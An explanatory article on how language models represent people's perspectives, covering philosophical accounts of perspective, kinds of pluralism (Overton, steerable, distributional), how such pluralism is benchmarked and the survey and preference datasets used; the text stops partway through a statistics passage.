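# Representing Perspectives in AI Systems: What It Means, How It Is Done and How to Judge It

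## What it means to represent a perspective

People often ask large language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to represent other people's perspectives. A student might ask how a Catholic and a utilitarian would each judge assisted dying. A pollster might ask a model to fill in a questionnaire as a retired farmer would, or as a thousand different farmers would. A city council might want an automated delegate to put the residents' case at a meeting. These tasks are different enough that a model that serves the student well may serve the pollster badly.

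### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens so far. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might put the highest probability on "be". To write a longer text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the computation again. It may always pick the most likely token, or it may draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same question can get different answers on different runs.

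The model is an artificial neural network, made up of layers of simple units with a numerical weight on each connection between them. In pretraining, developers run the network over a body of text, often trillions of words long, and gradually adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result, called a base model, continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so it may respond to a survey question with an answer or with another survey question.

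Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, and then on people's rankings of its replies, to make helpful, honest and harmless replies more likely. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A persona is a character that a model takes on, through training or because a user asks for it.

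A model's context is everything it receives before it answers, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the format and language of the question, and any social setting these suggest. The weights normally stay the same from one user to the next, so if one answer sounds like a farmer and another like a bishop, the difference usually comes from the context. As the network processes a text, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether the writer leans left or right. They can also change the activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

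Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, distinguishes the bare model from the chatbot. The bare model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one, and by itself it does nothing. A chatbot wraps that function in two loops, one that draws tokens until a reply is complete and one that alternates turns between the user and the program. So "the model's answer on elder care" could mean the probabilities the function assigns to "yes" and "no", or the percentages the chatbot prints when asked for them, and the two can differ.

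### Why a perspective is more than a list of opinions

Researchers in language technology use the word "perspective" for many things. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, counted 624 computational-linguistics papers from 2025 with the word in the title or abstract, against 17 from 2015. They found 15 concepts in use under the label, from values and political ideology through stance and sentiment down to single claims. When they scored the concepts on four properties, a single scale from general to specific accounted for 62% of the variation. All 15 are things a reader can try to mark in a text, and facts about the author are treated separately. This approach suits someone who wants to sort news articles, but it leaves out whatever produced the text and would produce the next one.

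The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2019), in *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding*, describes a perspective as an "open-ended disposition to characterize", a standing tendency to notice certain things, explain them in certain ways and respond accordingly. Her later handout, *Perspectival Framing With Pictures and Words* (Camp, 2023), shortens this to "a style of noticing, relating, and responding".

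Applying such a disposition to a particular subject produces what Camp calls a characterization, an intuitive overall picture of that subject. Features in this picture can be prominent, central or both. A feature is prominent if people notice it early and recall it quickly, either because it helps to classify the subject (the shape of a snake's pupils, for someone who wonders whether it is poisonous) or because it stands out from its background. A feature is central if it explains many of the others. Camp's rough test for centrality is to imagine the subject without the feature and see how much else has to change. A feature can be one without being the other. In Camp's example, Donald Trump's hair may be highly prominent in someone's picture of him without explaining anything about him.

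An invented survey shows how a list of opinions can miss all this. Suppose pollsters ask two groups of equal size, North and South, "Should grown children take in parents who can no longer live alone?" The groups and the figures are made up:

| | Yes | It depends | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| South | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Both together | 45% | 20% | 35% |

Two people in North, Ruth and Daniel, both answer yes. They also agree that the state should pay for home nurses, that no law should force children to help, and that daughters do too much of the work, and they would give the same answers however long the questionnaire was. But when Ruth hears of a frail mother, she thinks first of the years the mother spent looking after her children, and if a son refuses to take her in, Ruth puts it down to ingratitude. Daniel thinks first of what care homes are like, and if a son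 refuses, he wonders whether the flat is too small.

Ruth and Daniel have the same recorded opinions, but Camp's test still distinguishes their perspectives. If the mother had walked out when the children were small, Ruth would be less likely to say yes, while Daniel's answer would stay the same. If an excellent care home opened in the next street instead, Daniel would be less likely to say yes.

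The pollsters could have found the difference between Ruth and Daniel by asking two more questions, about absent mothers and excellent care homes. But no list of questions would be complete, because a perspective, as Camp describes it, generates pictures of indefinitely many subjects and also governs how each picture changes with new information. Any finite set of answers will probably fit more than one perspective.

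Camp has another reply, which is stronger and easier to contest. She grants that someone could in principle write down the whole content of a characterization, including which features are prominent and what explains what, but she denies that endorsing all of it is enough to have the characterization. In *Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry*, Camp (2020) compares this to the well-known drawing that can be seen as either a young woman or an old one. A viewer may accept that the young woman's necklace is the old woman's mouth and still not see the old woman. Similarly, the structure of a characterization has to operate in a person's thinking, and accepting a correct description of it doesn't guarantee that. Camp is writing about people, and whether anything in a language model plays the role of intuitive thinking is a further question.

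People can also share a perspective but differ in their opinions, as Camp argues American evangelicals do. She cites a 2008 Pew study in which 51% of them held that religions other than Christianity can lead to eternal life, and a 2011 Pew survey in which 95% of evangelical leaders called such beliefs incompatible with being a good evangelical. She still counts the dissenters as sharing the perspective because they notice, care about and explain much of the world as more orthodox evangelicals do. The polls support her claim that evangelicals disagree about doctrine, but she gives no figures to show that they share a perspective.

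Learning more facts might not give Ruth and Daniel the same perspective either. Camp argues, mainly about science, that different explanatory purposes call for different ways of dividing the world into kinds, so several perspectives would remain even if people had all the facts. She also admits that it is hard to say when two perspectives are the same, and prefers to describe how much they overlap and how stable they are.

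*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) offers a partial measure of perspective, using book reviews from the website Goodreads. It splits each review into sentences, groups sentences of similar meaning across the reviews of one book, and defines a review's perspective as the share of its sentences in each group. If six of Ruth's ten sentences about frail parents concern what children owe and four concern money, her perspective is the pair of numbers (0.6, 0.4). This measures what a reviewer pays attention to, which is close to Camp's prominence and which a star rating can't show. It captures centrality at best indirectly, since two reviewers can give equal space to the heroine's divorce and explain it in opposite ways. The paper reports that some models and prompts came close to covering the range of human perspectives, but that rarer perspectives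 remained under-represented.

### Six senses of "represent"

The requests at the start of this section differ because "represent" has at least six senses. The invented survey gives an example of each.

| Sense | Example | What success would be |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a view | A user asks why most people in South say no | The reasons and figures are correct |
| Voice it | A user asks for an answer as someone from South would give it | People in South recognize the answer as one of theirs |
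| Match how common it is | A pollster collects 1,000 separate answers in the role of people from South | About 200 yes, 200 it depends, 600 no |
| Encode it internally | The model processes a letter from someone in South | The activations carry the writer's outlook, and the output depends on it |
| Hold it | Nobody has mentioned South, and the model's answers still notice and explain things as people there do | The pattern lasts across subjects and contexts |
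| Speak for those who hold it | A model puts South's case to a committee on elder care | South has authorized this and can withdraw its consent |

The entry for "hold" is provisional because philosophers disagree about what it takes to believe something and whether a model could do it. The senses also combine. Researchers who call for "pluralistic" models may want a range of views in one answer, a specified view on request, or answers that match the distribution of views in a population, and these draw on different rows of the table.

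### How a model can succeed in one sense and fail in another

The best evidence concerns describing and matching. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and repeated the request 200 times. It answered A every time. When they asked it in a single request to state the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. When they swapped the two percentages, it answered B every time, which suggests that it was not ignoring the instruction.

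The problem also appeared with real opinions. Jang and her co-authors compared two ways of using the model to estimate the public's answers to 100 questions from American polls. In the first, the model answered each question in the role of 100 different people, with demographic profiles that matched a real poll. In the second, they asked it once for the percentage of people who would choose each option. They scored both by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for two distributions to match. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The role-played answers scored 0.46 and the direct request scored 0.22. In a smaller check, they put the same question to the same imaginary person 50 times, and all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases.

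Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) reported in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* that models estimate a group's opinions better by stating percentages than by simulating answers.

The invented survey shows how this affects a pollster. Suppose a model gives South's most common answer, no, in all 1,000 runs. Any single answer represents South fairly, since 60% of people there would say no. But together the answers leave out the 400 people who would have said something else, which puts them at a distance of 0.4 from the real figures. This is flattening, which makes the members of a group sound more alike than they are. If the model also answers yes every time for North, the distance between the groups is 1, twice the true distance of 0.5. The pooled result, half yes and half no, is only 0.2 away from the true total, so someone who checked only the total would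 miss most of the error.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found a doubling of about this size in real models. They put 59 economic questions from a 2019 American poll to three base models and to the post-trained version of each, and had the models answer in free text as Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and members of other groups. The post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups by a factor of about two. The base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. When the task was to state the percentages, the post-trained models generally did better. These are the average distances from the real answers for the largest pair, from the Olmo 3 family:

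| | Answering one person at a time | Stating the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Post-trained model | 0.427 | 0.185 |

So the training that improved the description seems to have damaged the match. The base model's lead is less impressive than it looks, because an even split across the four options would have scored 0.271. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, however, the base models beat the even split in almost every comparison. The leading companies do not release the base versions of their strongest models, so nobody outside can check whether those models show the same trade-off.

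Describing a group and voicing one of its members can give different results even for the most common answer. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three models state the percentage of people in a country who chose each answer in the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. They also recorded the probabilities each model gave the answer options when replying as a typical member of that country. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the one the model would have given in the role. The stated percentages were better at matching the real spread of answers, but not clearly better at identifying a country's top answer. Checking a model's description of South therefore gives a user limited grounds for trusting its imitation of someone from South.

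Encoding needs a different kind of evidence. Millière and Buckner set two main conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must reliably carry information about that thing, and the rest of the computation must use that information. A probe that can tell from a model's activations whether a letter came from North or South shows only that the first condition is met. To show that the second is met, a researcher has to alter the information and see the output change accordingly. In a case Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural made a model worse at choosing the verb form. Such a test is needed because a model's activations could contain complete information about South's outlook while the model still answered like North.

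Camp's point about the drawing also separates describing a perspective from holding it, at least for people. A historian can describe a crusader's outlook in detail without sharing any of it. Voicing a perspective is harder to tell from holding it, because a good performance and a real conviction may look the same throughout a conversation. Camp suggests that the more varied the contexts in which someone shows the dispositions, the more plausible it is that the perspective is their own. She allows that some cases may have no principled answer.

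Speaking for a group requires authority that comes from outside the model. An elected delegate can negotiate for South even if she misjudges her voters, at least until the next election, while a pollster with perfect figures has no authority to do so. Better descriptions or better matching would not give a model that authority, though people in South would have good reason to refuse it to a model that gets their views wrong.

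## Choosing what the model should do with disagreement

People in North and South disagree about elder care, so anyone who builds a model to answer questions about it has to decide how the model should handle the disagreement. The model could set out all the views (Overton pluralism), answer from one of them (steerable pluralism), or give each view as often as people hold it (distributional pluralism). Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) introduced these names in *Position*, and later researchers have widely adopted them.

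### Three definitions

Sorensen and colleagues start from a question, x, and its possible answers. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. They call it reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions of their own, for example for safety. The set of all reasonable answers to x is the Overton window, W(x), after the political scientists' term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. The definitions are then:

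- A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response contains every answer in the window and nothing outside it, so that M(x) = W(x). A single response can do this by bringing the answers together.
- A model is steerably pluralistic if, given x and an attribute a (a value, a school of thought or a group of people), it produces a response that is consistent with a or follows from it.
- A model is distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as a stated group of people, the reference population, would be.

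An Overton answer to the invented survey's question about taking in frail parents would give the arguments for and against, and the circumstances that might decide it, such as dementia or a flat with no spare room.

To get a steerable answer, the user might ask for the view of someone who thinks children owe their parents for the care they received. The model should then say yes for that reason, as Ruth would, but less firmly if the mother had walked out. "Answer as someone from South" is a vaguer request, because real people there give all three answers.

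A distributional answer only shows up over many runs, in which the shares of yes, "it depends" and no should match South's.

### Matching the aim to the use

An Overton answer probably suits someone deciding whether to have her mother move in with her, because it would give her several views to think through. Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton answers for advice because models often give confident but inconsistent advice, and this advice sways people.

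But they would not make the decision for her. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave models clinical cases in which different values favored different treatments. The models' explanations averaged 0.86 out of 1 for mentioning the values on each side, but then committed to one choice. A patient could therefore read a balanced explanation and still get a recommendation from a model that nearly always puts the same value first.

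Steerable pluralism suits a novelist who needs a devout character, or a company that wants a model to apply the company's policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) considers the company's case and sets a stricter standard, requiring the model to adopt the policy rather than just reproduce its usual results. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed widely in how well their decision process matched the organization's. Suppose a care agency ranks applicants by medical need, and older applicants happened to have greater need in its past cases. A model that ranked people by age would do well on those cases but would rank a young stroke patient too low.

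Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a town or try out a questionnaire before sending it to real people. Jang and her co-authors found that models often state percentages better than they reproduce them, so a pollster who only needs a forecast may not need a distributionally pluralistic model. Sorensen and colleagues advise against this aim where a model's behavior needs tight control, as in customer support, where what a customer is told about refunds shouldn't vary at random.

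### Where the aims conflict

If a model can answer only "yes", "no" or "it depends", each answer covers one view out of three, however well the answers match South's percentages over many runs. If the model can write a paragraph, it can cover all three views, but it will give much the same paragraph every time. If a pollster coded all those paragraphs as "it depends", the results would be 0.8 away from South's real distribution, on the scale where 1 means no overlap. The model could add the percentage of people who hold each view, which Sorensen and colleagues suggest as a guard against false balance, but its own answers still wouldn't match those percentages.

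An early experiment found this trade-off in real models. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and collected five answers to each question from each version. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into yes, no, both and other. The base model mostly took one side. The post-trained model presented both sides far more often, and its five answers to the same question were more alike. Its answers were also longer, averaging 412 words compared with the base model's 37, which left more room for a second view. The test was fairly easy because each question had only two sides to cover.

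Some of the conflict seems to come from how developers train models. Sorensen's 2025 dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, reports that current instruction training makes models worse at matching distributions and at following a specified view. An alternative method improved several kinds of pluralism as well as instruction-following. So one model could perhaps learn to do all three things on different requests, although a one-word answer still couldn't cover three views, however the model was trained.

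### Scoring a model on more than one aim

Sorensen and colleagues also define three kinds of benchmark, or standard test, for cases where a model has several things to do well.

A multi-objective benchmark reports each score separately. Suppose model A scores 0.8 for covering views and 0.3 for staying in a role, model B scores 0.5 and 0.7, and model C scores 0.4 and 0.6. B beats C on both, so C can be ruled out. To choose between A and B, someone has to decide how much each objective matters. With equal weights B wins by 0.60 to 0.55, but if coverage counts for 80% of the total, A wins by 0.70 to 0.54. Sorensen and colleagues call a rule for combining the scores a commensurating function, and they want testers to state it openly.

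A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can adapt to different rules of this kind. The tester has the model follow each rule in turn, scores its behavior by that rule, and adds up the scores. A model that can make only one trade-off loses points whenever the rule requires a different one.

A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how each member of a chosen group would rate an answer, then combines the ratings with a welfare function. One family of these functions has a parameter, α, that sets how much inequality between jurors counts against an answer. At α = 0 the function is the ordinary average, at α = 1 it is the geometric mean, and as α grows it approaches the lowest rating. Suppose one juror from North and one from South rate two answers. The first answer gets 9 and 1, and the second gets 4 and 4. The first has the higher average (5 against 4), but the second has the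 higher geometric mean (4 against 3) and the higher lowest rating (4 against 1). Choosing α is therefore a moral decision about how much the worst-served juror should matter.

Many philosophers deny that all values share a common scale. If they are right, weighting one value against another makes little sense. Sorensen and colleagues accept that their trade-off benchmark is incompatible with this view. A multi-objective benchmark avoids the problem as long as nobody combines the scores.

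### Naming whose disagreement it is

Only the definition of distributional pluralism mentions a reference population. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) argues that every claim of pluralism is incomplete until it names both an objective and the people whose judgments decide whether the model has succeeded. Its taxonomy therefore has two layers, the objective (Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism) and the group of people (a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by something like age or religion). A single country's population can count as a "whole population" if the researchers don't divide it further.

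The invented survey shows why the second layer matters. Suppose a developer counts an answer as reasonable if at least 15% of people give it. Only 10% of people in North say "no", so North's window contains only "yes" and "it depends", while South's contains all three answers. A response that presents "yes" and "it depends" therefore covers all of North's window but only two of the three answers in South's.

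A model can also closely match the overall frequencies while getting each group's frequencies wrong. Wu and Bodhwani show that the overall match can even be perfect, as it would be if a model swapped North's percentages with South's.

Their rule fits steerable pluralism less well. People in the South can judge an answer given as someone from the South. But the arguments of utilitarian philosophers seem a better authority than a poll of utilitarians for judging a utilitarian answer. Wu and Bodhwani accept that roles and values need their own kind of evidence, and they leave such work out of their count unless it also tests a defined group of people. For claims about doctrines, it seems enough to name what the answer is judged against, even if that isn't a population.

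Wu and Bodhwani applied the taxonomy to 70 works public by October 14, 2026. Only 29 specified both an objective and a human reference clearly enough to qualify. Some tested several combinations, which makes 38 assignments:

| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

None of the four eligible Overton works divides views more finely than by whole population. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* takes its reference views from people's free-form replies and reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* describes its subject as distributional pluralism, but Wu and Bodhwani list it under Overton because they count a study of coverage as distributional only if it also models frequencies.

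One person coded the works using strict criteria, so an empty cell doesn't prove that nobody has tried. Wu and Bodhwani acknowledge that the empty steerable cell depends heavily on coding conventions. The Overton gap looks more serious. None of these works tests whether a model covers the range of views within a religious minority, for example, or whether it can distinguish views that every group shares from views particular to one.

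### Who decides what is reasonable

The 15% threshold was arbitrary, and it excluded an answer that one in ten people in North believe. The main objection to Overton pluralism is that the word "reasonable" hides such choices about which answers to include. Replacing it with "mainstream" doesn't help much. The rating guide in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tells raters to fail an answer that ignores opposing mainstream perspectives without good reason, but it requires only two mainstream viewpoints. An answer about South that gave only "no" and "it depends" could pass, although a fifth of people there say yes.

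Steerable pluralism also requires someone to decide which views a user may request. Distributional pluralism requires someone to choose the population, and they may also want to filter out harmful opinions. But filtering makes the forecast inaccurate. If a developer removed the yes answers from South, the overall share saying no would rise from 60% to 75%.

Political philosophers have long debated how to handle disagreement. John Rawls, whom *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes, regarded "a plurality of reasonable yet incompatible comprehensive doctrines" as the normal result of people reasoning under free institutions. He sought principles of justice that citizens could accept despite these differences. Besch (2013), in *On Political Legitimacy, Reasonableness, and Perfectionism*, objects that political liberalism is dogmatic and exclusivist because it gives a full say only to people who are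 already reasonable in a substantive sense. A developer could make the same mistake by defining "reasonable" in a way that excludes critics and then claiming that no reasonable view is missing.

One reply is to use the views people demonstrably hold. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had 1,208 Americans each answer three questions from a pool of 60. For each question, participants wrote their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other people, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their view. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as a viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if that group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models scored 0.39 on average, where 1 would mean covering every viewpoint on every question.

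With this method, experts no longer choose the list of views, and the people who hold a view decide whether a model has covered it. But someone still has to decide how finely to divide opinion. On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. A response that covered only the largest, with 61% of participants, and a mixed position, with 5%, would score 0.33 if all viewpoints counted equally and about 0.66 if they counted by size. If the algorithm had merged the four missing viewpoints into one, the first score would have doubled, even though neither the response nor anyone's opinion had changed. And if the statements gave opinions without reasons, the algorithm would put Ruth and Daniel in the same group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call the scores "situated measures, not universal truths".

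Another reply is to have people validate the views. Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several well-sampled groups which views they regard as relevant or defensible, and recording who proposed each view, who validated it and where they disagreed. This could keep a view that few people hold but many respect, though it could also let a majority exclude a minority's view. If most people in North called "no" indefensible, a pooled result would omit the 10% who believe it, so the records need to keep the groups separate.

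Neither reply helps with a view that never gets onto the list. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project on public spaces in which participants came up with 634 concepts. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, and majority votes then turned people's judgments into training data for an image model. If the workshops dropped a participant's concern, she couldn't bring it back by voting on pictures. The invented survey has the same weakness because it has no option for people who think neighbors should share the care.

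Mushkani accepts that some claims must be excluded, such as claims that deny other people equal standing. He asks whoever excludes a claim to identify it, give the reason, say who made the decision, preserve dissent where that is safe, and provide a way to appeal. There would still be a gatekeeper, but people could see and contest the decision. The objection therefore seems decisive against a model that supposedly covers "all reasonable views", but it is much weaker against a claim to cover the views of a named group by a published rule.

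### Disputes of value and settled facts

An answer shouldn't count as reasonable just because many people believe it. Taken literally, the definition by Sorensen and colleagues allows this, because a false answer with many believers passes the test of "significant swaths" even when the evidence has settled the question. But they introduce the window for questions without a single established answer, so the sensible reading is to look for a correct answer first and use the window only if there isn't one.

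Philosophers of education have a similar debate about which questions teachers should present as open. In 2008 and again in *Revisited*, Michael Hand defended what he calls the epistemic criterion. Roughly, a question is open only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. If disagreement alone were enough, Holocaust denial would count as one side of a controversy. Someone still has to judge what goes against reason, but others can check that judgment against the evidence.

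Many real questions mix facts with values. Suppose 30% of people in South wrongly believe that the law requires children to take in their parents. A model that forecasts opinion in South has to reproduce the mistake, and a model that plays someone from South may voice it. A model that advises a family should correct it. Some people would then stop answering yes, while others would still believe that children have a moral duty whatever the law requires, and an Overton answer should include that view.

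## Choosing whose views count and recording them

Once a developer has named a reference population, someone has to find out what its members think, usually by asking a few of them, and the result depends on who is asked. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people rate replies from 21 language models, then simulated letting small groups of the American raters pick one model for everyone. The smaller the group, the more likely it was to pick a model that suited the whole sample badly. Groups of 100 white raters tended to choose better for the average American than mixed groups of 100, but worse for Americans who were not white. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice among the four or so models they were shown.

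Raters have limited say in the values a model learns. Their judgments become the "human preferences" used in training, but managers and clients often decide which values raters should look for, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

### From group labels to inferred values

The weakest evidence about what people think is a group label, such as "woman, 70, from South". A label helps a researcher decide whom to ask and compare results between groups, but it contains no opinions. A model given only a label has to infer the opinion from its training, and may produce a stereotype. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked an Anthropic model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model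 gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, though only about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer.

An invented profile adds detail. It might describe a retired bus driver from the South who sings in a choir and nursed his father. Such profiles are useful for testing whether a model can follow a detailed description. But they don't record any real person's answer to the question, and Wu and Bodhwani note that a large collection of distinct profiles doesn't show how common any of them is.

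*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) compared invented profiles with real survey answers as a basis for training data, using the same number of examples and the same generation method for both. Training on data from invented profiles reduced a model's distance from India's scores on a separate cultural survey by 7.0%, while training on data from Indians' own answers reduced it by 18.1%. The comparison covered only India, but the result is what one would expect if invented profiles mostly reflect what the model already associates with the country.

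Recorded answers and ratings are the most direct evidence of people's views. If Ruth answers yes to a question, that is good evidence of her view on that question, in that wording, on that day, but it doesn't reveal her reasons. Ratings of chatbot replies are harder to interpret than survey answers because they also reflect taste. Kirk and colleagues found that longer replies scored higher and refusals lower, although such features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

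A value profile is a short description of someone's values, which a model can infer from that person's ratings. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one model write the profile from some of a person's ratings and trained another to predict the rest from it. They scored predictions by their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating. The usable information in a piece of evidence is the amount by which it lowers the average loss:

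usable information = loss without the evidence − loss with the evidence

Suppose a model's loss is 1.00 when it is given no information about a person, 0.90 when it is given her earlier ratings and 0.92 when it is given only her profile. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.10 and the profile by 0.08, so the profile keeps 80% of the usable information. In the four large datasets that Sorensen and colleagues tested, profiles from their strongest model kept over 70% of this information. Earlier ratings generally predicted best, then profiles, then demographic labels. The exception was a set of political polls, where labels that included political affiliation predicted better than profiles.

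So a profile is weaker evidence than the ratings it is based on, but the person it describes can read and correct it. She should have the chance to do so, because people with different values can give the same ratings, as Ruth and Daniel's identical answers show, and the model may guess the wrong values.

### The main datasets

Three of the main datasets come from opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which is built from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. The paper uses Pew's weights, which correct for groups that are over- or under-represented among the respondents. All the questions are multiple-choice and in English, and Pew put them to Americans.

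Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. It gives the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each answer, so it doesn't show who disagrees with whom within a country. Some countries also lack answers to some questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a processed version with 2,088 questions and 28,763 country-question pairs, or about 14 countries per question.

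*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced SubPOP, a dataset that covers more questions than OpinionQA but fewer American groups. It includes 133 questions from a polling organization other than Pew, so researchers can check whether a model trained on Pew's questions also does well on those. SubPOP stores group percentages, so researchers can't use it to tell whether the people who said yes to one question also said yes to another. The paper describes OpinionQA as having about 500 questions, a third of the original number, so two papers that report OpinionQA scores may not have used the same questions.

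PRISM and Community Alignment record people's reactions to chatbot replies. Kirk and colleagues created PRISM by having people describe themselves and their values, talk to models about topics they chose, and score the replies from 1 to 100. Each score is linked to the self-description of the person who gave it. The British and American samples roughly match the census, but the participants as a whole are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all speak English.

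Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) collected the Community Alignment dataset in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters explained their choice in 44% of all comparisons, which could help distinguish someone like Ruth from someone like Daniel. Only a subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

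PLURAL, from 2026, has about twice as many comparisons, but no person made any of them. Agarwal and colleagues had models turn people's answers to an international values survey into everyday dilemmas, each with a reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they would reject.

| Dataset | What it records | Whose views | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 1,498 poll questions | 60 groups | United States |
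| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556 poll questions | National populations | Many countries |
| SubPOP | 3,362 poll questions | 22 groups | United States |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 people | 75 countries of birth |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 people | 5 countries |
| PLURAL | About 500,000 synthetic comparisons | 2,000 people | 20 countries |

The number of people matters more than the number of comparisons when judging how well a dataset represents a population. HH, an older Anthropic dataset that Zhang and colleagues use as a reference point, has 169,352 comparisons from just 115 people.

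### Views missing from the options

A rater can only choose among the replies on offer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply is secular, a devout rater has to choose by length or tone, and her choice will look like a preference for secular comfort. Recruiting more devout raters wouldn't help, since they couldn't choose the missing reply either.

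This is a real problem because models tend to write replies with similar values. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, and had them choose among replies written to reflect traditional or secular values, or to stress security ("survival" values) or self-expression. People within every country differed widely. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

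Drawing more replies at random is an inefficient way to get a traditional one. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four replies contained at least one traditional reply. If every reply had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a set would need 17 replies to have a 50% chance of including one.

For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write several replies together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because a reply with one view makes another reply with that view less likely. In their tests, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a reply stressing security rose from 30% to 53%. Raters in Community Alignment began each conversation by choosing among three such replies and one ordinary reply.

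When Zhang and colleagues trained models on ordinary samples, even samples from 21 different models, the training barely moved them towards any chosen value. When they used the more varied replies, the trained models beat the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both picked the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the missing options than about what people would think of the trained models.

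However, a model writes all the options, and 40% of the sets still had no traditional reply. If the model rarely produces a view even when asked for variety, that view will stay out of the data unless a person adds it. Written comments help a little, because raters can describe the reply they wanted and didn't get.

### How finely a sample can be divided

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen people a yes-or-no question and half say yes. The 95% margin of error is

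1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points either way. Now suppose the pollster divides the sample by five age bands, two sexes and four regions. That makes 40 cells, and if they are equal in size, each has 25 people. The margin in each cell is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.196,

or about 20 points. Two such cells would have to differ by about 28 points before the pollster could be reasonably confident that the difference was real. Even if opinion were evenly split in all 40, about two would probably land outside the 20-point margin by chance, and someone looking for distinctive groups would find them. To get the 3-point margin in every cell, the pollster would need 40,000 people.

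PLURAL has the same problem despite its size. With 100 people per country, the margin of error on an even split is about 10 points, and writing more dilemmas from the same people's answers doesn't reduce it. Suh and colleagues measured this kind of sampling error in OpinionQA by repeatedly resampling the respondents and comparing the new percentages with the originals. The average distance was 0.013 for people aged 65 and over but 0.043 for people who had not finished high school. Researchers can therefore judge less precisely how well a model represents the second group.

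One remedy is partial pooling, which moves a small group's estimate towards that of a larger group. The weight on the small group's own result is

w = d² / (d² + s²),

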